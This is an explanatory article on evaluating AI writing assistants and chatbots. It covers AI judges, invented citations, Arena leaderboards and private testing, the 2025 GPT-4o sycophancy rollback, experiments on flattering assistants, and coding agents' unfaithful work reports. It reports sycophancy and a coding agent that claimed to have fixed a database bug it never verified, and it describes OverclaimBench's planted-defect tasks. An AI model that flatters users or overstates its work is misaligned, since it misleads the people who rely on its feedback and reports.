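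AI judges seem to assess language better than substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and had it mark papers that AI models had written for a Polish legal examination. GPT-4o's scores for style and language were similar to the examining committee's. But it missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee had noted, and it barely distinguished much better papers from much worse ones.

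Two changes help, one of which is to give the judge a good text to compare with. In *RAVEL* (2026), 36 annotators with writing backgrounds scored AI-written texts from 1 to 5, and an AI judge had to say which of two texts they had scored higher. *RAVEL* also tested the judge without parts of its set-up, such as the rubric or a high-quality reference text. The reference text mattered most, improving the judge's performance by 36% on one type of task. People who ask a chatbot to grade a draft rarely have an excellent version to give it, so published agreement rates may be too optimistic for that use.

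The other approach is to replace one broad question with many narrow ones. In *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote rubrics for professional questions, and graders marked each criterion as present or absent in an answer. On a scale like the one for the fiction readers, agreement between two experts was 0.59, and agreement between the better AI judges and the experts was about 0.60. A rubric makes grading more consistent, but a grader who follows it will ignore serious faults it doesn't list.

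### Tracing claims to sources

To check the facts in a text, an evaluator splits it into separate claims, finds the source for each one and decides whether the source supports it. One of the largest such evaluations of AI assistants is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union produced with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news.

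The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a summary of the results. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies in 20%. These figures add up to 51%, so at least 6% of answers had both. Checking only the facts would miss the sourcing problems, the more common of the two, because an answer can be true even when the linked article doesn't support it.

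Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three must have averaged about 35%, so the overall figure of 45% describes none of the four well. The full BBC/EBU report finds improvement since an earlier BBC study but warns that the results are not directly comparable. Broadcasters have an interest in how assistants credit their journalism, which may have made their reviewers stricter about sourcing. The assistants have changed since 2025, so the method and the types of error are now more useful than the exact rates. A companion BBC/EBU toolkit lists the errors in detail, from invented links to an overconfident tone.

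An invented citation is easier to detect because a program can search for it in a catalogue of published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references this way, in 2.5 million papers from four large scientific collections. References to works that don't exist rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and the study's conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932. The count includes only false citations that the papers' writers didn't notice, so it reflects how often people miss them more than how often assistants produce them.

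In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models supplied citations on request, and the share that were invalid ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan. Letting the models search online did not consistently help. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that none of the models cited anything unless asked to. Asking for "five references" to support a finished paragraph therefore creates the risk of invalid citations.

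False citations are hard to spot by eye. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which invented articles were always attributed to real journals and had links more often than genuine ones (18% versus 5%). The same review mentions a test in which ChatGPT, asked a second time, repeated its invented titles but changed the years. Asking again can therefore expose an invented citation if its details change, but a repeated title is not evidence that the article exists.

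A catalogue search also can't show whether a real article supports the sentence that cites it. Someone has to read the article, so audits like the broadcasters' take much more work than counting missing references.

### An edit that loses a qualification

All these procedures start from the finished text, so they can miss something that an assistant has taken out. Suppose a charity worker writes this for a report to a funder:

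> We ran the tutoring in six schools last year. The pupils who attended finished about four months ahead of their classmates in reading, but teachers chose who attended, so some of those pupils might well have got ahead anyway.

She asks an assistant to make it clearer and gets this:

> Last year we ran tutoring in six schools. Pupils who attended finished about four months ahead of their classmates in reading.

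The new version is easier to read, and every statement in it is true. But it no longer mentions that teachers chose the pupils, so the funder will probably conclude that the tutoring produced the whole gain.

| Procedure | Does it catch the loss? |
|---|---|
| Readers rate the edited version alone | No, because nothing in it looks wrong |
| Readers choose the better-written version | Some may notice, but many will vote for the shorter one |
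| A checker traces each claim in the edit to the charity's data | No, because the remaining claims are true |
| A grader uses a rubric | Only if it includes how the pupils were chosen |
| A program measures how much of the edit the writer keeps | No, and if she accepts it all, the edit looks like a complete success |
| A checker looks for each claim of the original in the edit | Yes |
| The writer reads the deletions in a marked-up copy | Yes, if she reads them carefully |

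Ordinary fact-checking compares each claim in the edited text with its sources, which finds what an assistant has added or distorted. To find what the assistant has left out, the checker has to list the claims in the original and look for each one in the edit. An expert in education might miss an omission when reading only the edited version, but would see it at once if shown both versions side by side and asked about meaning instead of style.

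A large drop in length is a warning sign that is easy to spot, and this edit cut the paragraph from 51 words to 21. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), editors at a professional service that corrects academic English followed a rule to preserve the author's meaning, and the median length of a document changed by only 6.5 words. A large cut is a good reason to read the deletions, though it doesn't prove the edit did damage, since a wordy draft may need cutting.

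Such losses happen even when the user asks for only a small edit. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three AI models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, removed "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edited sentence is grammatical and still concludes that America is not ready, but the reason it gives now contradicts that conclusion.

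The students had also revised their own essays after comments from an expert, which gave Abdulhai and colleagues a human baseline. On a measure of how much the mix of words changed, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which made the smallest changes of the three models, averaged 0.48 when asked for a general revision. The models' edits also shifted the essays in a common direction, while the students' revisions varied in direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns, which took out much of the first-person voice.

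Measures like these count every change, including improvements, so they can't show how many edits damaged the meaning. The models also received the expert's comments, and some of these concerned content, so they could conflict with an instruction to correct only the grammar. The comments don't fully explain the results, because emotional language changed even more without them. All three models were the smaller, cheaper versions of their families, and all the essays were on one topic. The study gives good reason to check edits against the original, but it doesn't establish how often a current leading model would drop a qualification from the text.

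### How much the writer keeps

Companies that offer writing assistants can easily record whether users accept their suggestions, but acceptance doesn't necessarily mean approval. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, measured acceptance in two randomised trials. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini. Some participants could earn a bonus for originality, and the others could earn one for technical quality.

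Their "adoption" score divides the final text into overlapping sequences of words, ten words long for the stories and three for the much shorter pitches. The score is the share of these sequences that appeared in one of the assistant's replies and that the writer had not typed first in the request. A writer who borrows the AI's whole plot but rewrites every sentence can score close to zero, so Jo and Raghavan also used a measure that allows for paraphrase, and it gave similar results.

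In the pitches, median adoption was 87% among people rewarded for quality and 67% among those rewarded for originality. Both groups used the same model for the same task, so the difference reflects the writers' goals rather than the quality of the suggestions. Adoption also depends on expertise. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors on average made smaller edits to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, but those with doctorates edited the AI-written ones more heavily. Less experienced authors took fluent writing as a sign of quality and changed less of it.

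The choice of denominator also matters when measuring how much AI text survives editing. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) followed experts who revised an AI-drafted report on climate change. Most of the AI's sentences survived in some form, but most sentences in the final report were new because the experts made it much longer. If 70 of a draft's 100 sentences survive in a 200-sentence report, the writers have kept 70% of the draft and written 65% of the report themselves.

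Writers are not always good judges of whether a text still sounds like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI-written text to match their own style. Their edits brought it closer to their style, but the edited text was still more like AI writing than like their unaided writing, even for some who felt that it captured their style. Comparing a text with several samples of the writer's own work is therefore a better test of voice than asking the writer.

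Satisfaction can be misleading in a different way. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write essays on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an assistant. Those who relied on it heavily said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. Heavy users were also 69% more likely than the control group to write an essay that took no side. The trial assigned access at random, but participants decided how heavily to use the assistant, so some heavy users may have had weaker opinions from the start.

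### Similarity across many texts

Some faults also can't be seen in any single text. If thirty students hand in good essays that make the same argument, a teacher who reads only one will give it a high mark without noticing the similarity. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that evaluations of quality alone can't detect this, because quality can rise while the essays become more alike.

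In Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 293 writers each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing about the AI. Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. Usefulness covered how well the story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

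To compare the stories, Doshi and Hauser used a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the average of the others in its group. That is about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI, so the effect was real but modest. The writers had little reason to worry about it, since each ended up with a better story.

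Similarity scores need a fair comparison, because two answers to the same question will always have something in common. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models converge on a narrow range of answers, partly because their replies to one prompt were far more alike than their replies to unrelated prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded the similarity level that the earlier paper had treated as convergence. The earlier paper's own pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. For example, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the replies compared it to a river.

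Neither paper compared the models with people answering the same prompts, so neither can show whether the models are less varied than human writers. Experiments that include a human group provide better evidence. In Jo and Raghavan's trials, the AI's first drafts were strikingly alike, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". Participants made the drafts much more varied by editing them and asking the AI for changes, but on 19 of 28 comparisons their final texts were still significantly more alike than those of people writing alone. Rewarding originality clearly increased variety in the pitches. Results in the smaller story trial were mostly in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

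*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested where in the process a person makes the most difference. Each story passed through a chain of contributors who planned it, wrote it, and then reviewed and revised it twice. Stories made entirely by AI scored 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for stories made entirely by people. But the raters were not experts, and Chakrabarty's trained writers might have disagreed with them. The AI stories also varied less, scoring 0.19 on a measure of variety compared with 0.53 for the human stories. For example, two separate AI chains that started from the same prompt both produced a story in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

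Li and colleagues then gave one role to a person and left the rest to AI. The stories became more varied when a person did either the planning or the revising. Readers rated the human-planned stories as highly as the all-AI ones, but rated the human-revised stories lower. The experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, and all the stories came from four prompts, so the size of the effect may differ for current assistants.

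## Ratings by users and AI judges, and how agreement raises them

When a user clicks the thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply, the company learns that she liked it, but not whether it was right. These ratings are cheap to collect, so companies use them in large numbers to compare and train models. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the ratings will make agreeable assistants look better than they are. Training on those ratings may then make the next model even more agreeable.

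### From votes to a ranking

The best-known ranking based on users' votes is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports players. It gives each model a strength, s, and assumes that

probability that A beats B = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

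A computer then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Rankings usually show these strengths on a scale where a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in strength.

Suppose 100 people compare models A and B, and 60 prefer A. Another 100 compare B and C, and 75 prefer B. A third 100 compare D and C, and 70 prefer D. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, B is 3 times as strong as C, and D is about 2.3 times as strong as C. Setting C at 1,000 points gives these scores:

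| Model | Opponents | Share of votes won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 60% | 1,261 |
| B | A and C | 57.5% | 1,191 |
| D | C | 70% | 1,147 |
| C | B and D | 27.5% | 1,000 |

D won the largest share of its votes but ranks third because it was compared only with the weakest model. A and C were never compared directly, but their scores imply that A would win 82% of votes against C.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, list the assumptions behind such predictions. The votes must be a fair sample, a chain of comparisons must link every model to every other, and if model A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. The last assumption can fail for assistants. If A writes better emails than B, B writes better code than C, and C writes better poems than A, their order in a single ranking will depend on how many voters ask for emails, code or poems. Arena therefore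 also publishes separate rankings for subjects such as coding and writing.

Small differences in score mean little to an individual user. A model with a 10-point lead should win about 51% of votes against its rival, and one with a 100-point lead should win 64%.

### How AI judges produce scores

To use an AI judge, an evaluator gives a language model the task, one or more answers and a set of instructions, and software records the verdict. The judge may choose between two answers, score a single answer, or assign it to a category.

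Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a judge of the last kind to measure sycophancy. It classifies each claim in a user's message as valid, false, contested or impossible to verify, then rates the assistant's response on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim (0) to explicitly endorsing it (6). If the assistant failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, the judge records inappropriate agreement. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 examples. The three had discussed their disagreements before settling on their labels, so agreement with outside readers might be lower.

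A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, a longer answer, one with headings and bullet points, or one written in its own style. An evaluator can check for the first three biases by changing only the feature in question. If the judge picks the first answer again after the two swap places, it is responding to position. If adding repetitive sentences to an answer raises its mark, the judge is responding to length. Removing headings and bullet points tests whether the judge favours them. A preference for the judge's own style is harder to isolate, because rewriting an answer in another style may also change its quality. An evaluator can instead check whether the judge rates its own model's answers more highly than human readers do.

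Running every comparison in both orders and combining the results is a simple way to correct for position bias. It doesn't correct for length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either order.

A judge's instructions can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for human values that might lead a judge to reward sycophancy, and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the verdicts of judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down one of these values. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest even though the team deliberately looked for values that would produce one, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. But it shows how instructing a judge to reward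 supportive answers can also lead it to reward answers that fail to correct the user.

A scoring rule can also mislead even if the judge applies it perfectly. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of agents based on signals from real sessions, such as how often users made them retry. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, one of these signals, steerability, measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. An agent that made many mistakes had many chances to score, while one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. In September Arena changed the rule to count every turn it could judge. In October it fixed a similar flaw in a score that rewarded agents for recovering from failed commands but not for avoiding failures.

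### Correcting votes for position and style

Human voters have biases too. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the model on the left of the screen, and also models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies in the chat.

Arena corrected for both preferences by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry calculation. Suppose two models are equally strong, but the one on the left wins 54% of the votes. Adding 28 points to whichever model is on the left accounts for this, so neither gets credit for its position. If sides are assigned at random, position gives no model a lasting advantage anyway. The preference for the same company is more serious because it helps companies whose models people already use. But some of it may be deserved, since a reply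 that fits the earlier conversation may be better. The votes alone can't separate that benefit from familiarity.

The same method can adjust for length or formatting by estimating how much each raises an answer's chance of winning. This works only if the effect is similar across the votes. In August 2025 Arena found that response style affected votes differently in web searches than in ordinary chat, and it returned its search ranking to the plain Bradley-Terry model while it investigated.

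A length correction can also remove deserved credit. If one answer to a question about deleting files is longer because it includes a warning to make a backup, voters may prefer it for the warning. A correction based only on word count will attribute part of that preference to length. An answer can also flatter the user without being longer or having more bullet points, and a correction for those features will not remove the undeserved credit it gets for flattery.

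### Private tests on Arena

A company that tests many versions of a model and releases the highest scorer can benefit from luck, much like a company that films ten attempts at a task and publishes the best. Singh and colleagues analyzed data from 2 million Arena comparisons and found that a few companies were doing this on a large scale. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. Arena did not publish the scores of versions the companies chose not to release.

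Singh and colleagues simulated how much this could help. In the main text they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but their summary of the same simulation gives about 100 points from testing 10. Arena correctly replied that the size of the gain came from the differences between versions that the researchers had assumed, not from Arena's data. The best of 20 versions will on average beat the typical one by almost twice the standard deviation of their scores, so assuming a larger spread produces a larger gain.

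The researchers also tested Arena by submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores was normal statistical noise. Singh and colleagues argue that a company allowed to keep the higher score benefits from that noise, even when the copies are equally good.

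More votes reduce this kind of luck. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high. Arena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the company releases that luckiest model, the extra points gradually disappear as Arena collects new votes.

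New votes don't remove a lead that a version gains by suiting Arena's voters better. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is "a positive thing". That depends on whether the voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. Willison (2025) reported in April that, according to Arena, Meta had customised the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard to appeal to human preferences. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added Meta's public release to its tests.

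Arena initially responded to the paper by saying that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison thought this missed the paper's point. The reply doesn't resolve the problem, because the company has already used the private scores to choose which model to release.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received 30%. To test whether such data helps, they trained a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little effect on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests scored by an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard.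 The result still suggests that a model can learn to score better with a particular kind of judge without improving much on other tasks.

Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any company could test as many versions as its capacity allowed and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It counted nine private tests for Cohere itself in 2025, including some of models that interpret images.

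Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies can still test several versions privately, receive the results privately, and withdraw an unreleased version during testing. If a company releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had requested after finding that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though only 47 were officially retired. But it has not adopted their main recommendations, which were to strictly limit the number of private versions and publish every score. The preliminary label addresses luck in the scores, but readers still can't see how many versions a company tried or how the others performed.

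### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

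OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. In the final stage of training, the model writes responses, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a user may give a thumbs-up because the model praised a bad plan. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

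OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good. In a small trial that gave some users the new version and others the old one, those with the new version seemed to like it. Experts who spent time talking to the model were less comfortable. Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It chose the favourable test and trial results over the experts' impressions and released the update.

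That decision shows how several measures can agree without confirming one another. The trial recorded what users liked, which the new training signal also rewarded, so a favourable result was weak evidence that the training had not gone too far in pleasing them. The experts were few and their complaint was vague, but they were judging the model against OpenAI's written rules for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

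Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain models early and give feedback. In its first post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to training and system prompts.

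OpenAI called its explanation of the causes an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. We therefore can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. The case shows that a model can do well in user trials and still behave badly enough for its maker to withdraw it within days.

### Experiments on personal advice

Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence that agreement raises ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two, with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, participants read about a dispute in which online readers had judged one person to be in the wrong. They imagined being that person and read an AI response that either supported or criticised that person's actions. In the second, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real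 conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic assistant.

In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic responses 9% higher on average. They also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. But its advice reduced their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. A company that looked only at ratings and return visits would have judged the sycophantic assistant to be better.

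People also choose sycophancy when they can compare it with alternatives. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, unlabeled and in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third or so expected if people had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

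All three assistants had the same instructions about tone and formatting, so the preference probably reflects the agreement more than a friendlier style. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants felt more understood and validated by a sycophantic assistant than by a neutral one, but did not rate its practical advice significantly higher. Over a three-week study, people who used the sycophantic assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral or challenging one did.

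These experiments concern personal problems, where people may reasonably want sympathy as well as advice. Someone debugging a program has more reason to want correction. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on a technical task cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that sycophantic help could stop novices from correcting their misconceptions. A novice may already have the wrong explanation for why a program fails, and an assistant that agrees with it sends her looking for the bug in the wrong place.

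### Four versions of one assistant

Naveed and Fain (2026) compared ratings with accuracy more directly in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They created four versions of an assistant from the same model, GPT-5.4 mini. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, point out flaws, and change its mind only for a good reason. They told the "soft-sycophantic" version to affirm users first and raise concerns gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version never to say that a user was wrong. The baseline had no special instructions.

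They first tested the four versions without human participants. In one test, the assistant answered factual questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer. In another, the assistant judged the same personal conflict twice, once from each side.

| Version | General knowledge, no pressure | Correct after repeated challenges | Told both sides they were not at fault |
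|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The first column shows that the four versions had about the same knowledge, so the differences under pressure came from their instructions. The hard-sycophantic version's 8.7% is not very surprising, because it was instructed to back down. The baseline's result is more relevant to ordinary use, because it had no instruction to please people. It ended with the wrong answer about 40% of the time, and on three other tests it agreed with users' stated opinions in 72% to 80% of cases, where a neutral assistant would score 50%.

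#### Discussing opinions

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Each person used one version throughout and rated it from 1 to 5. The objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. After statistical adjustment, it scored significantly lower than all three other versions on respect and satisfaction, and significantly lower than the baseline on trust.

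The experiment can't show that people rated the assistant lower because it was accurate. The accuracy scores came from factual questions, while the participants discussed contested opinions that had no correct answer. The objective version was also told to be direct, keep its answers short and skip unnecessary praise, so participants may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all their assistants the same tone.

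The results also suggest that more sycophancy does not always bring higher ratings. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust. The baseline already agreed with people most of the time, and its average satisfaction score of 4.41 out of 5 left little room for improvement. Making an assistant much less agreeable than usual may therefore lower its ratings, while making it even more agreeable adds little. A company comparing two ordinary products that are both this agreeable might not see any effect of sycophancy on ratings.

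People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. The objective version lowered people's confidence in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline, although the evidence for an overall difference between versions became uncertain after correcting for testing several outcomes. Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad on a contested question, but users may enjoy a conversation less if it leaves them less sure of themselves.

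#### Revising emails

Another 198 people used the assistants to improve two emails, one complaining about the wrong pair of headphones and one about a noisy neighbour. They wrote each draft alone, asked for feedback at least twice, and made the changes themselves. The assistants could suggest a word or short phrase but could not rewrite the email.

An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, marked every draft from 0 to 5 using the rubric for an English-language test. It marked each draft separately, without knowing which assistant the writer had used or whether the draft was the first or last. Emails improved by 0.30 points on average. People with the objective version added about 15 words, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between the four versions.

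This result does not rule out a difference large enough to matter. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the 95% interval for the objective version's advantage over the baseline runs from −0.13 to +0.18 points, and 0.18 points is more than half of the average improvement. The emails were also easy to write, so there may have been little for better criticism to fix. An AI judge did all the marking, so the results may not reflect changes that a customer-service worker or property manager would have cared about.

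Everyone in the experiment received AI feedback, so there is no way to tell whether the feedback improved the emails. Some people might have improved their drafts just as much by rereading them. Naveed and Fain also don't report satisfaction ratings for the writing task, so it's unclear whether people preferred a less critical assistant when working on their own text.

### Praise for the user's own work

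Naveed and Fain tested whether an assistant changes its feedback when the user claims to have written a text. They used arguments, mathematical solutions and poems from SycophancyEval, an existing set of tests. The assistant commented on each piece twice, once after a neutral request and once after the user had said, for example, that they wrote it. GPT-4o then judged which comments were more positive, making each comparison in both orders to reduce any effect of position.

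The table shows how often the comments became more positive after the user's statement, leaving out ties. A result of 50% would mean the statement made no difference on average.

| User's statement | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| "I wrote" it | 64.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| "I did not write" it | 48.0% | 45.6% | 39.1% | 37.6% |
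| "I really dislike" it | 7.1% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Saying that the user wrote the piece made the baseline's comments more positive in about four out of five comparisons, excluding ties. Saying that the user liked it had an even stronger effect, and saying that the user disliked it almost always made the comments more negative. Agreement can therefore make feedback too harsh as well as too kind. Instructions to be objective greatly reduced the effect of saying the user liked the piece, but did not remove the effect of saying the user wrote it.

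The percentages measure how often the comments changed in a certain direction, not by how much. A slightly warmer opening sentence could count as much as a completely different verdict. Still, a writer who wants useful criticism has good reason not to mention who wrote the draft or what she thinks of it. She could also submit it twice, saying once that she likes it and once that she dislikes it, and give more weight to the comments that appear both times.

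### Whether preference data rewards agreement

These experiments might suggest that training assistants on human preferences is enough to make them sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on three collections of human choices between AI responses. One came from Chatbot Arena. Another, HH-RLHF, came from paid workers who chose the more helpful response, and the third, Community Alignment, from people in five countries. An AI judge scored how much each response agreed with the user.

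| Collection | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

People chose the more agreeable response somewhat more often than the less agreeable one in the first two collections, but hardly more often in the third. Some of that preference was justified. When a user made a valid factual claim, for example, people in the Chatbot Arena data favoured the more agreeable response by 14.2 points. Treating every preference for agreement as a preference for sycophancy would therefore exaggerate the problem.

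Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. In their Chatbot Arena data, however, the preference was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, larger than for valid factual claims. The same difference was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Preference data can therefore reward sycophancy, but how much depends on who makes the choices, what they are discussing and what instructions they have. The researchers did this work at Meta, which trains its own models, but they published their code so others can check the analysis.

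They recommend checking preference data separately for valid and invalid claims before using it for training. A company could then give less weight to votes that reward agreement with a false claim, without teaching the model to argue with users who are right. This would depend on an AI judge correctly deciding which claims are false, though the team still found an overall preference for agreement when it repeated its analysis with two other judges.

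Besides training, information about the user can make an assistant more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave 14 models a profile of the user immediately before the user's message. This raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, more than twice the effect of training on the emphasised values. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. An evaluator who tests an assistant in a fresh account may therefore see more disagreement than a regular user whose assistant has months of notes about her.

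## What assistants report about their own work

When a coding agent finishes a long task, it usually writes a work report on what it did and found. People who delegate such tasks often read the report instead of following the work, and use it to decide what to inspect, accept or redo. A new agent that continues the job in a later session may also rely on the report, because it often has no other account of the earlier work.

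*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that reported fixing a problem it had not fixed. A user complained that a program was failing because its database had no tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then examined the routine for the first time. The routine split the database instructions into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment (a note for human readers). Every chunk did, so none of the instructions ran.

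The agent had changed the code as it described, but it had no evidence that the change worked. Restarting the server would have shown that the change didn't work, but the agent left the restart to the user.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure how accurately agents describe the extent of their work. In each of its five tasks, an agent must write a one-page brief based on a collection of files in which the researchers planted one to four defects.

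| Task | Files | Example of a planted defect |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review a company's server configuration | 100 | An alarm for fraud problems has its response switched off |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | The program checks permission for only the first account in a batch |
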